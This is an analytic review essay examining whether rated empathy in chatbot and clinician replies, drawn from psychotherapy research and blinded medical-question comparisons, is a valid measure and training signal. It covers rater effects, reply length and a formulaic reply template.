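If empathy is a skill that therapists bring to all their clients, therapists whom many clients rate highly should get better results. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* tested the equivalent prediction for the alliance, the working partnership between client and therapist. Therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances did not have better outcomes, but the difference between a client's rating and those of the same therapist's other clients did predict outcome. Some pairs may suit each other, or clients who are improving may give higher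 ratings, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations. A much larger analysis, *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, points the other way. It pooled 152 studies and found that the correlation between alliance and outcome varied with the ratio of patients to therapists, which it used as an index of the therapist's contribution. Therapists therefore probably do contribute something, but both analyses concern the alliance, and the result for empathy could differ.

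Gratitude for recovering is a less likely explanation for observers' ratings, because the observers weren't the ones being treated. But the ratings could still reflect which clients are easier to empathise with. Early research cited by Elliott and colleagues found that therapists showed more empathy to clients who were brighter and had less severe problems. Those clients might have done well with any therapist, in which case observers' high empathy ratings would have predicted their recovery even though empathy didn't cause it.

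A study of crisis calls partly avoids this problem. In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, ratings of a helpline counsellor's empathy had almost no correlation with the caller's distress at the start of the call, so counsellors evidently didn't get high ratings merely because their callers were calmer to begin with. On two of three scales, higher empathy ratings went with lower distress at the end of the call (correlations of −0.41 and −0.44). But a rater who hears a caller calm down may credit the counsellor for it, and distress at the end of a call doesn't show whether the caller was safe the next day.

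The most convincing design scores therapists before they meet their clients, so the clients' improvement can't influence the scores. Elliott and colleagues describe work by Anderson and colleagues in which therapists responded to videos of clients behaving in difficult ways. Scores for these responses predicted how well the therapists' real clients later did, and a larger study replicated the result. This is encouraging for developers, who do something similar when they rate a chatbot's replies to test messages. However, the scores combined empathy with other interpersonal skills, so the result doesn't show that empathy was responsible.

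Separating empathy from other qualities is difficult even in ordinary therapy research. The early review that found a correlation of 0.53 between clients' ratings of empathy and positive regard also found one of 0.62 between empathy and congruence, or genuineness. In another study, empathy, congruence and positive regard all depended so heavily on one general factor (loadings of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.87, where 1 is the maximum) that the three scores were nearly interchangeable. One possible explanation is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every specific rating. Some analyses of individual questions do find a separate empathy factor, so the halo effect may not be the whole explanation.

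Observers' scores may depend on a similar overall impression. Flückiger (2018) reported that, across more than 300 studies, the alliance predicts outcome whether the client, the therapist or an observer rates it. Observers who hear two people working well together may therefore predict a good outcome whether they are rating empathy or collaboration. This overlap does little harm to prediction, but a model trained on such scores may learn whichever quality is easiest to imitate.

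A randomised trial could settle much of this by giving some therapists extra empathy training and leaving the others as they are. This design avoids the objection Elliott and colleagues raised in 2011, that researchers can't ethically assign clients to therapists known to be unempathic. Meta-analyses have found that training makes people more empathic, but Elliott and several co-authors wrote in 2023 that its effect on clients' outcomes was unknown. Without that evidence, researchers can't use the correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome to estimate how much clients would gain if a therapist's empathy score rose.

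### Counting reflective statements

*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, a 2023 review by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, also raises doubts about training a model to produce empathic language. Therapists use empathic reflections to tell a client what they have understood, for example by summarising a story or naming a feeling the client has only hinted at. Many training courses teach reflections as a basic skill. The review pooled 214 results from 43 samples with 2,710 clients, and compared the presence or frequency of reflections with how well therapy went.

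Therapists' reflections had virtually no relationship with success, however the studies measured it. The overall correlation was 0.02. It was −0.01 for what clients said immediately after a reflection, 0.04 for how helpful clients found a reflection when they reviewed the recording, and 0.03 for outcome after treatment (1,734 clients, interval from −0.06 to 0.13). Reflections that guessed at unspoken meaning did no better than simple ones. Summaries (0.15) and reflections of a client's wish to change (0.12) had somewhat higher correlations, but neither was statistically significant.

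The reviewers could have missed a small benefit because they entered a result as zero when a study reported only that it was not significant, which pulls the average down. But the 2011 review followed the same rule and still arrived at 0.31. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, which would make reflections look less useful than they are. This possibility is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't easily explain why clients who replayed their own sessions rated reflections no more helpful than other responses.

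Elliott and colleagues conclude that a reflection helps only if it comes at the right moment and fits what the client means, and if the therapist adjusts it when the client signals that it doesn't fit. They illustrate this with two extracts from therapy with a woman they call Paula. Late in treatment, she describes becoming more assertive and worries about going too far. The therapist sums up the balance she wants, standing up for herself without putting people off, and Paula agrees before the therapist has finished.

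An earlier session went less well. When Paula talked about feeling like a failure, the therapist offered an ambitious guess about how she was criticising herself. Paula said nothing at first, then sighed heavily. After a further pause of nearly nine seconds, she said "no" and began to give her own explanation. The therapist had missed the earlier signs of disagreement, and the mistake briefly strained the relationship. The therapy as a whole still had a good outcome.

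Both of the therapist's responses score the same in a count of empathic statements. A rater who saw only the failed one might even rate it higher, because it goes further beyond what Paula had said and sounds more perceptive. Her silence and sigh afterward show that it was wrong, but a comparison of two single replies leaves them out. A chatbot could learn from the user's next message that it had misunderstood, if its training rewarded it for changing course.

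The explanation based on timing and fit is plausible but largely untested. It comes from 21 studies in conversation analysis, which examines in detail how people take turns in conversation. The reviewers found no quantitative research on whether skilful reflections work better than clumsy ones. The conversation analysts counted a reflection as successful if the client agreed with it or made progress in the conversation. Agreement is weak evidence of benefit, since people readily agree with a flattering account of themselves.

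A role-play experiment gives some further reason to doubt that talking about feelings is enough. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists focused either on the client's emotions or on solutions. They rated their own empathy higher when they focused on emotions, but the clients' average ratings on the Barrett-Lennard scale were almost identical, at 58.4 and 58.2.

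Global ratings of empathy predict therapy outcome but the number of empathic statements does not, so skilled observers must be responding to something beyond the statements. However, the simulated patients in Japan and the observer in Geneva gave higher scores to medical students who put empathy into words. Training a model on scores like theirs could therefore reward it for the statements alone.

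### When comfort gets in the way

Some clients do badly with a very empathic therapist. Elliott and colleagues cite an older review that found this among people who were highly sensitive, suspicious, poorly motivated and hostile to authority. They suggest that a truly empathic therapist would notice this and hold back. That is reasonable, but it means the most empathic response may not look empathic to an observer.

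Nook and Zaki (2026), in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, argue more generally against maximising empathy. In their model, a therapist takes on a client's distress through experience sharing, which affects what the therapist says and does, and this in turn affects the client. Therapists can control how much distress they take on, and the right amount depends on the treatment. Nook and Zaki illustrate this with two invented clients.

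Betsy has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She fears that germs on doorknobs will kill her, and she washes her hands for hours a day. In exposure therapy, she agrees to hold a doorknob for 15 minutes and not to wash until her next meal. Her fear has to rise and then subside without her washing, so that she learns she can bear it. A therapist who feels too much of that fear may reassure her or let her stop early. Both of them then feel better, but Betsy hasn't learned that she can bear the fear and will probably keep washing. The therapist should share less of her distress while paying close attention to what she is feeling and how she might try to escape it.

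Charles uses cannabis heavily and has left earlier therapists because they talked down to him. His treatment is motivational interviewing, in which the therapist helps a client explore their own reasons for change without judging or instructing them. Nook and Zaki recommend more of every part of empathy for him, including experience sharing, even though the therapist may find his shame and frustration unpleasant to feel. If the therapist instead argues with him about the cost of cannabis, he becomes defensive and leaves.

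Nook and Zaki distinguish concern about a client's immediate discomfort from concern about the client's life in the long run. The two coincide when someone has just been bereaved, but they conflict when Betsy asks to let go of the doorknob. If raters had to choose between a reply telling her she had done enough for today and one encouraging her to hold on, many would probably find the first more empathic. But it would be the worse reply for her, and a model trained on such choices would become more likely to give it.

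The evidence for this model is uneven, and Nook and Zaki acknowledge that several of its claims are untested. They cite studies in which therapists who reported more empathy delivered exposure therapy less well, but therapists' reports about themselves are a poor guide to how patients see them. They concede that the support for experience sharing in motivational interviewing is weaker still. The 2011 meta-analysis also found no sign that empathy harms clients in cognitive-behavioural therapy, which includes exposure therapy. The average correlation there was 0.31, the same as the overall figure. However, it came from ten samples of mixed treatments, which could easily hide an exception for exposure sessions.

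The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Nook and Zaki want therapists to share less distress in some sessions, but they think understanding the client and caring about the client's long-term welfare are probably always helpful. Betsy might well resent her therapist while she is holding the doorknob, then give the same therapist a high empathy rating at the end of a successful treatment. If so, her rating would depend on when researchers asked for it.

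## Blinded comparisons of chatbot and clinician replies

The best-known evidence that chatbots sound empathic comes from blinded comparisons. Researchers take a real patient's question and have someone other than the patient score a clinician's reply and a chatbot's without knowing which is which. The scorer is in much the same position as a contractor who compares replies to produce preference data, since neither asked the question or will learn what happened to the person who did.

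### Medical questions on Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later studies in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers' medical questions. In December 2022 they put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each question with both replies in random order, chose the better reply, and scored "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5.

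The chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. Across the three raters, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies averaged 4 or more ("empathetic" or "very empathetic"), compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The professionals also preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of their 585 evaluations.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot's reply opened with sympathy, described how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes and listed the symptoms that would mean seeing a doctor. Raters gave the chatbot's reply 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33.

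Sympathy doesn't explain all the high scores. The chatbot also got 4.67 for empathy on a reply about a head injury that offered no sympathy, only an explanation of concussion, a list of danger signs and advice about rest. The physician had sent only a list of danger signs. The raters judged the physician's information slightly better, but they gave that reply 2.33 for empathy and all three preferred the chatbot's. They apparently counted effort as good bedside manner. That is defensible, since many clinicians consider helpful action part of empathy, but it makes the empathy score hard to separate from thoroughness. Among the physicians' replies, empathy and quality scores correlated at 0.59.

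Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated their scale, that the raters were coauthors of the paper, and that raters may have mistaken length for empathy (the chatbot's replies were about four times as long). The physicians were unpaid and had no reason to write more than the question needed, so their replies show what doctors write on a forum, which may be well short of what they could write.

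The design can show that readers who haven't been told the source find a chatbot's text more empathic than text clinicians sent. It can't show whether the person with the injured eye rinsed it, how either author would have handled a frightened second message, or whether the person felt understood, because nobody asked them. Single replies to medical questions also can't support the claim that AI might be better than therapists at the emotional core of therapy, although people have taken the result as proof of it, according to Quartz, a business news site.

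### The pooled result

By late 2024 there were enough similar studies to combine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found 15, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians for empathy. Both exceptions concerned dermatology. Thirteen of the 15 studies had data suitable for pooling. Their average standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between two averages divided by the spread of scores, was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

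Howcroft and colleagues translate this into a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply would be the one with the higher empathy score. The conversion assumes that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. If someone draws one score at random from each set, the difference between the two averages 0.87 standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. Therefore

P(chatbot scores higher) = Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.62) ≈ 0.73

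where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. By the same formula, the confidence interval runs from 65% to 80%.

That interval describes the average across studies, and the studies disagreed enormously. Chance accounts for only about 3% of the variation between their results (a heterogeneity of 97%). Nine of the 13 show the range:

| Messages | Authors of the human replies | Raters | SMD (above 0 favours the chatbot) |
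|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | Laypeople and health professionals | 2.08 |
| Medical questions on Reddit | Volunteer physicians | Health professionals | 1.91 |
| Medical questions on a German forum | Specialists | Patients and physicians | 1.44 |
| Mental health questions on Reddit | Licensed professionals | A psychology student and an intern | 0.97 |
| Questions at a hospital reception | Nurses | Laypeople and health professionals | 0.79 |
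| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | Physicians, nurses and other staff | Health professionals | 0.48 |
| Questions about lupus | Rheumatologists | People with lupus and rheumatologists | 0.23 |
| Questions about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | People with multiple sclerosis | 0.15 |
| Dermatology questions | Dermatologists | Laypeople and physicians | −0.99 |

For the nine studies of GPT-4, the average was 1.03. The published figures imply that the true difference in a new, similar study could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 2.1. By the conversion above, the chance that the chatbot scores higher could be anywhere from even to 93%. For the four studies of GPT-3.5, the average was 0.51, and the confidence interval included zero. A later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), reported a pooled SMD of 1.02. But it pooled only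 four studies, and the ten it reviewed include some that Howcroft and colleagues already covered, so it adds little independent support.

Only two of Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies used replies that clinicians wrote to their own patients with access to the patients' records. The SMDs were 0.48 for the clinic messages and −0.99 for one of the dermatology studies, both well below average. Most of the chatbots' large wins came against people writing to strangers. Clinicians may write more considerately to people they know, or their replies may fit better because they know the patient's history, but two studies are too few to tell.

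### The scale, the raters or the questions

Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with an unvalidated method, usually a single item scored from 1 to 5. The other study used the ten-question CARE measure and found an SMD of only 0.15, compared with 1.91 for Ayers and colleagues. The chatbots' advantage may nearly vanish when researchers use a validated measure. This is plausible because separate questions about listening, explaining and planning leave less room for a general impression of friendliness to sway the score.

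However, the two studies differed in almost everything else too. Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, had 1,133 Italians with multiple sclerosis rate answers to just four common questions. Five neurologists had written the human answers together in online meetings, which is a good deal more effort than a volunteer puts into a Reddit post. The average CARE scores depended heavily on the question:

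| Question | ChatGPT | Neurologists |
|---|---|---|
| What to do about feeling more tired in summer | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| What to do about a new lesion on a brain scan | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| Whether tiring on long walks means a relapse | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Whether an antibiotic is safe to take | 29.5 | 30.9 |

These averages imply an SMD of about 0.6 for the question on summer tiredness and about −0.14 for the one on antibiotics. The scale and the raters were the same throughout, so the gap came from the questions and the particular answers to them. A different set of four questions could have produced a different overall result. CARE is also an awkward fit here, because its items are about a consultation and the raters had only read a few paragraphs.

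Ayers and colleagues averaged three raters' scores for each reply. This raises the SMD, because averages vary less than individual scores and the SMD is divided by that spread. If any two of their raters' scores for replies from the same source correlated at 0.3, individual scores would have given an SMD of about 1.4 instead of 1.9. Averaging therefore explains some of the difference from 0.15, but not most of it.

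A more direct check keeps the replies and the empathy question but changes the raters. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 of the pairs that Ayers and colleagues had used and recruited 1,454 American adults online. Each adult read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and answered the original empathy item. The chatbot's replies still scored higher, 3.25 to 2.60, but the gap was 0.65 points, compared with 1.5 among the health professionals. In the paper's separate breakdown by what readers had been told about who wrote the reply, the gap was about 1 point.

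The scale can't have caused this reduction, because its wording hadn't changed, but the difference in raters may have. Professionals may be harsher on a colleague's curt reply than laypeople are, or more impressed by a careful one. The professionals had also seen both replies side by side, which makes a short answer look shorter, whereas the online participants had nothing to compare theirs with. To isolate the effect of the scale, researchers would need the same people to score the same replies on both CARE and a single item. Without that test, the low CARE result is a reason to distrust single items, but it doesn't prove they are at fault.

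### Patients and professionals rating the same replies

None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions themselves. Even in the hospital reception study, which included a randomised trial with real patients, the empathy scores came from people who read the transcripts. Some studies used both professionals and proxy raters who had the same illness as the patients. If the two groups agreed, it would matter less which group a developer hired.

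Patients and clinicians sometimes agree on which replies are more empathic. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the study of the German forum, both patients and specialists rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic than the experts'. In the dermatology study with clinic patients, both groups leaned towards the dermatologists, but only the physicians' preference was statistically significant. In a study of thyroid questions, patients and surgeons both favoured ChatGPT. Howcroft and colleagues describe the difference as larger, in statistical terms, among the patients (P < 0.001, against 0.007 for the surgeons). A P value also depends on the number and consistency of ratings, so it is weak evidence that patients saw a bigger gap.

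For *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected 55 questions in Chinese and 40 in English. Rheumatologists gave ChatGPT 0.46 points more for empathy than they gave their colleagues on a scale from 0 to 10, while patients considered the two comparable. But the group that favoured ChatGPT more differed by language, according to results that Howcroft and colleagues report. In Chinese, the rheumatologists favoured ChatGPT by 0.48 points and the patients by a non-significant 0.18. In English, the patients favoured it by 1.32 points and the rheumatologists by a non-significant 0.13. Chance may well have produced some of this difference, as it often does when researchers divide a small study into subgroups. Even so, nobody could use these rheumatologists' scores to predict the patients' scores.

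The sharpest disagreement comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. They obtained 4,257 real message exchanges between Chinese oncologists and people with cancer, and had GPT-4 answer the same patient messages. Three oncologists and 20 people undergoing cancer treatment scored both sets of replies for empathy. The next table gives the share of replies that each group placed in the top two of five categories.

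| Purpose of the message | Raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70% | 17% |

Training a model on the oncologists' scores would push it towards GPT-4's style of answering in both kinds of conversation. Training it on the patients' scores would push it strongly away from that style when the patient was facing a decision about treatment, which is also when a bad reply can do the most harm.

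The patients may have been responding to something besides empathy. In the messages about treatment, they considered 93% of the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy but only 51% of GPT-4's. A reply that a patient doesn't trust may seem uncaring, or a general suspicion may have lowered every score. Also, only 20 patients judged the thousands of replies, with two scoring each exchange, and a different 20 might have had different tastes.

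Another group of people with cancer disagreed with this panel. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), patients rated chatbots' replies to questions about cancer as more empathetic than physicians'. So the raters' diagnosis alone doesn't determine the result, which also depends on which patients take part, what the messages are about and how good the human replies are.

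### Newer models and recognisable authors

Nearly all of these results concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now mostly of historical interest, but the basic finding has held for at least one set of newer models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on health questions from Reddit. Assessors rated the physicians' replies significantly more negatively than the chatbots' in every domain except the use of references. They also rated GPT-5 as less empathetic than Gemini, so a newer model does not necessarily sound as warm as a competitor's. The physicians' replies were still brief forum posts, however. Mehta (2026) reports that at a 2026 rheumatology congress, both patients and rheumatologists rated answers from GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as empathetic, but the comparison was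 with Google Search.

Comparisons are less one-sided when clinicians put more care into the text. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (August 2026), thirty health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. The texts were written by physicians alone, by AI alone, or by AI with a physician's revisions. An estimated 43% of empathy scores for the physicians' texts were at least 4 out of 5, compared with 42% for the AI's texts and 85% for the revised drafts. The professionals evidently valued something that the physicians added, though the scenarios were invented and no families of dying patients rated the texts.

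Raters may also recognize a chatbot's reply even when the author's name is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of experience each tried to identify which of 70 replies came from the chatbot. One made a single mistake and the other two made none. The chatbot's replies were more than twice as long as the physicians', which must have made them easier to identify. Raters in two other studies may often have recognized the chatbot too, because Ayers and colleagues removed only phrases that explicitly revealed it, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and Bai and colleagues removed only disclaimers and advice to see a professional.

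A rater who recognises the chatbot can favour it or penalise it, so knowing that blinding failed isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot's scores are too high or too low. Sometimes raters can't identify the chatbot. Quartz describes a 2025 study in which 830 people read responses from 13 therapists and GPT-4 to couple-therapy scenarios. Participants couldn't reliably tell whether a therapist or GPT-4 had written a response, but they still gave GPT-4's responses higher scores for warmth and connection.

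### Patients rating messages written for them

Patient portals, the websites through which patients write to their clinics, could supply the missing evidence, because some hospitals already have AI draft replies for staff to check and send, and the patients who receive them could say how the replies felt. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, from May 2026, found 35 studies of such drafts. Most used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, staff used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used, so it would be hard to tell whether a patient's empathy rating reflected the AI's draft or the staff's edits. One pilot described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* had a usage rate of 20%.

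The largest survey of patients used invented messages. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system, using three vignettes about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Members rated how cared for they felt on a five-point scale, and GPT-3.5's replies scored 0.43 points higher than physicians' replies. Their reactions to learning who wrote a reply did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the topic. Unlike the coauthors who scored the Reddit replies, these raters were patients, and they still favoured the chatbot, though none of them was actually waiting for the scan result. The survey also compared only three replies from each source, so even thousands of ratings can't show how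 typical those replies were.

*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring recipients' ratings. At an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, the researchers gave 129 patients two explanations of their own diagnosis and treatment at the end of their visit. The ophthalmologist who had treated them wrote one, and GPT-5 wrote the other from the same clinical facts. The researchers put both texts under the same headings, aimed for 130 to 150 words in each, and did not tell patients which was which.

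The patients rated the doctor's text as more empathic than the chatbot's, 4.30 to 3.97 on a five-point scale (difference 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.44). Their score combined three items: the tone of the text, whether they felt understood while reading it, and whether it dealt with their concerns. Such comparisons usually favor the chatbot, but this one used a newer model and raters who knew what they had been worried about.

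The difference of a third of a point does not show that recipients prefer human empathy in general, because any of several features of the study could explain it. The texts were discharge notes rather than answers to questions. GPT-5 worked from a summary of the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, whereas the doctor had met the patient and could choose words to suit them. The prompt asked for a warm tone but also imposed a rigid format and forbade a closing remark, which left little room for the sympathy that raters reward in other studies. Keeping the notes equal in length may have removed another of the chatbot's usual advantages.

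The same patients were almost evenly divided over which text they preferred overall. Forty-seven chose the doctor's, 43 chose GPT-5's and 39 had no preference. They also gave the two texts similar scores for clarity, usefulness and trust. Standard preference data records only which text people prefer, so a developer who collected only that would have had almost no sign that these patients found one text more empathic than the other.

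## Experiments on length, effusive wording and the AI label

The chatbot scored below the doctor at the eye clinic in Split, where both texts had the same target length. In most other comparisons chatbots wrote far more than clinicians, so length could explain much of their lead. Sympathetic phrases could also explain much of it, and readers who know who wrote a reply may rate the author as well as the text. The second validity test is to change one of these features while keeping the understanding in the reply the same. Researchers rarely designed their comparisons for this test, but several of the comparisons allow a partial check.

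### Length

The physicians in the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues wrote 52 words on average, and the chatbot wrote 211. Longer replies from physicians got higher empathy scores, and the raters' preference for the chatbot weakened:

| Physicians' replies included | Evaluations that favoured the chatbot |
|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

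Ayers and colleagues point out that the chatbot outscored even the longest quarter of physician replies, but that quarter began at only 62 words, whereas three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. Raters were still mostly comparing a short text with a long one, so the analysis doesn't show which they would have chosen at equal length. It also doesn't show that length itself raised the scores, since a physician who writes a longer reply has probably thought harder about the question.

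Long replies don't always sound empathic. When one person asked the forum about bleeding and a painful swelling, the chatbot listed possible causes, including cancer, and described the tests a doctor might order. That reply scored 2.00 for empathy, while the chatbot's slightly shorter answer about bleach in the eye scored 4.67.

A better test is to ask the same model for a long reply and a short one. Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) did this in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, using ten questions from patients' electronic messages. Two versions of ChatGPT answered once at normal length and once briefly. Plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers also answered, and two medical students rated the empathy of every reply from 1 to 5. The chatbots' replies averaged 2.9 across both lengths, and the clinicians' averaged 2.0.

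The result for the brief replies alone is unclear because the published accounts conflict. Howcroft and colleagues report in a table that the brief replies did not differ significantly from the clinicians' (P = 0.125), but they write in the text that both formats scored above the clinicians. In a conference abstract, Soroudi reports that the brief replies scored clearly higher than the clinicians' (P < 0.001). However, the abstract lists the same average, 2.875, for the brief replies and for all the chatbots' replies combined. If both figures were correct, the full-length replies would also have averaged 2.875, and length would have made no difference. A copying error seems more likely.

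Even if the non-significant result is correct, it is weak evidence that brevity removes the chatbots' advantage. The design implies 20 brief chatbot replies and, since the abstract counts 80 replies in total, about 40 from clinicians. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with those numbers, the true gap must be about

2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/40) ≈ 0.77 standard deviations

or roughly two thirds of a point on this scale. If the brief replies had kept half of the chatbots' overall lead, a test this small would have missed it more often than not.

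Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to equalise length by telling three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. The 200 questions came from the same Reddit forum, and six specialists in cancer and palliative care scored the replies.

| Author | Average words | Average empathy score |
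|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.74 and 0.85 points higher than the physicians, with replies that were only slightly longer. Claude exceeded the length limit and scored highest, but it was also a different model, so the extra length may not explain its higher score.

Although the average lengths were equal, the two replies in a pair could still differ in length. The physicians' replies varied widely (the published interval implies a standard deviation of at least 80 words), while the two GPT models' replies hardly varied. Many physicians probably wrote well under 125 words and a few wrote far more, so the chatbot's reply was probably longer in most pairs. The study therefore weakens the length explanation but doesn't rule it out.

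Length may matter mostly when a reply is very short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 volunteers rated their satisfaction with replies to real messages from patients' records. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, about two sentences, and the AI's averaged 1,471. Satisfaction was higher for longer clinician replies (standardised coefficient 0.23, P = 0.002) but had no clear relationship with the length of the AI's replies (0.10, P = 0.16).

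These coefficients understate the contrast because one standard deviation of length was about 200 characters for the clinicians and 390 for the AI. If satisfaction varied about equally in both groups, an extra sentence from a clinician was associated with more than four times as much additional satisfaction as one from the AI. That pattern suggests diminishing returns to length, which would fit with the absence of a length effect in conversations that users rated themselves. However, satisfaction is not the same as empathy. The volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's answers about the heart, while clinicians gave their highest empathy scores to answers about hormonal conditions.

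Raters may be right to favour longer replies if the extra words contain extra help. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicted compassion ratings, but also that highly rated replies addressed several aspects of the situation and proposed actions. The rating fails the second test only if padding raises scores as much as extra help does.

### A formula that raters like

The clearest evidence that length isn't the whole explanation comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. The researchers hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer Reddit posts on topics such as relationships, work and mental health. They told three models to answer the same posts in 100 to 150 words, a limit GPT-4 Turbo far exceeded. Online participants then rated all 593 replies without knowing who had written them.

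| Writer | Average words | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 234 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

Llama's replies were 37% shorter than the human writers' and still scored 0.43 points higher. These writers were paid and had some relevant training, unlike the volunteers on the medical forum, so haste is a less convincing explanation for their lower scores. However, the researchers asked the people to write as a close friend would and the models to write as a peer supporter, and a stranger may find a close friend's tone less suitable.

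The researchers divided the models' replies into phrases and labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the post or giving advice. They then looked for a sequence of tactics that fit as many replies as possible. In the template they found, a reply may open with sympathy, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases the person's situation, validates their feelings and may add encouragement. The rest alternates between practical passages of advice, information and more paraphrasing, and supportive passages that validate, encourage or reframe the problem.

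| Writer | Replies that fit the template | Share of tactics covered in those replies | Share covered across all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 82% | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% | 83% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Because the researchers had fitted the template to these same replies, they also tested it on 1,000 new posts with three later models. It matched between 60% and 83% of the models' replies, but only 6% of the popular comments by Reddit users on those posts. This time a language model identified the tactics, and it agreed only moderately well with human coders (an average F1 of 0.70).

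The template is fairly loose, since tactics within a passage can repeat and come in any order. It includes seven of the ten tactics. In the first study, the models rarely or never used the other three, which are asking a question, offering personal help and describing a similar experience of one's own. Reddit users described their own experiences in 68% of their comments, which probably accounts for much of the difference between them and the models.

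A well-liked formula matters for the second validity test because a reply can follow it without understanding the user. The template specifies what each phrase does, but not whether it is right. A model has to read a post to paraphrase it, so following the template may require some understanding, but a reply that misread the person's problem could fit equally well. The effusive reply to the woman with the scan could be made to fit without mentioning what worried her. The shorter reply's question about whether her husband would want her to wake him depends more on her circumstances than anything else in either reply, but it has no place in the template.

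Raters also see the formula only a few times, whereas someone who regularly confides in a chatbot may read hundreds of replies. The study predicts that users will notice the pattern after several conversations, so raters' scores may overstate how empathetic the replies feel to a regular user. Ruben and colleagues suggest that chatbots' phrases in medical replies may impress people partly because they seldom hear them from doctors. If so, the chatbots' lead would shrink as such phrases became common.

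The study doesn't show that the template causes the high ratings. It compared average ratings by writer rather than comparing replies that fit the template with replies that didn't, and the models' replies also differed from the people's in other ways. Psychotherapy research gives some reason to doubt that the template helps by itself. Paraphrasing is close to empathic reflection, and the number of empathic reflections didn't predict how well therapy went.

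### Validation, reassurance and attention

Ruben and colleagues tried to identify the wording behind the ratings in their 65 pairs of replies. Eleven trained assistants, who didn't know who had written what, scored each reply for 13 features. The chatbot and the physicians differed most in how attentive and unhurried they seemed:

| Feature | Standardised difference (above 0 means more in the chatbot's replies) |
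|---|---|
| Seeming hurried | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 1.44 |
| Biomedical information | 1.28 |
| Validation or expressions of concern | 0.79 |
| Praise for seeking help | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 0.44 |

The features most typical of effusive writing, at the bottom of the table, differed less between the two groups of replies than signs of attention did. This counts against the idea that the chatbot did better only because it was effusive. However, the assistants judged "active listening" from the text alone, and a model can appear to listen by repeating the patient's symptoms. A longer reply also has more room for nearly every feature on the list.

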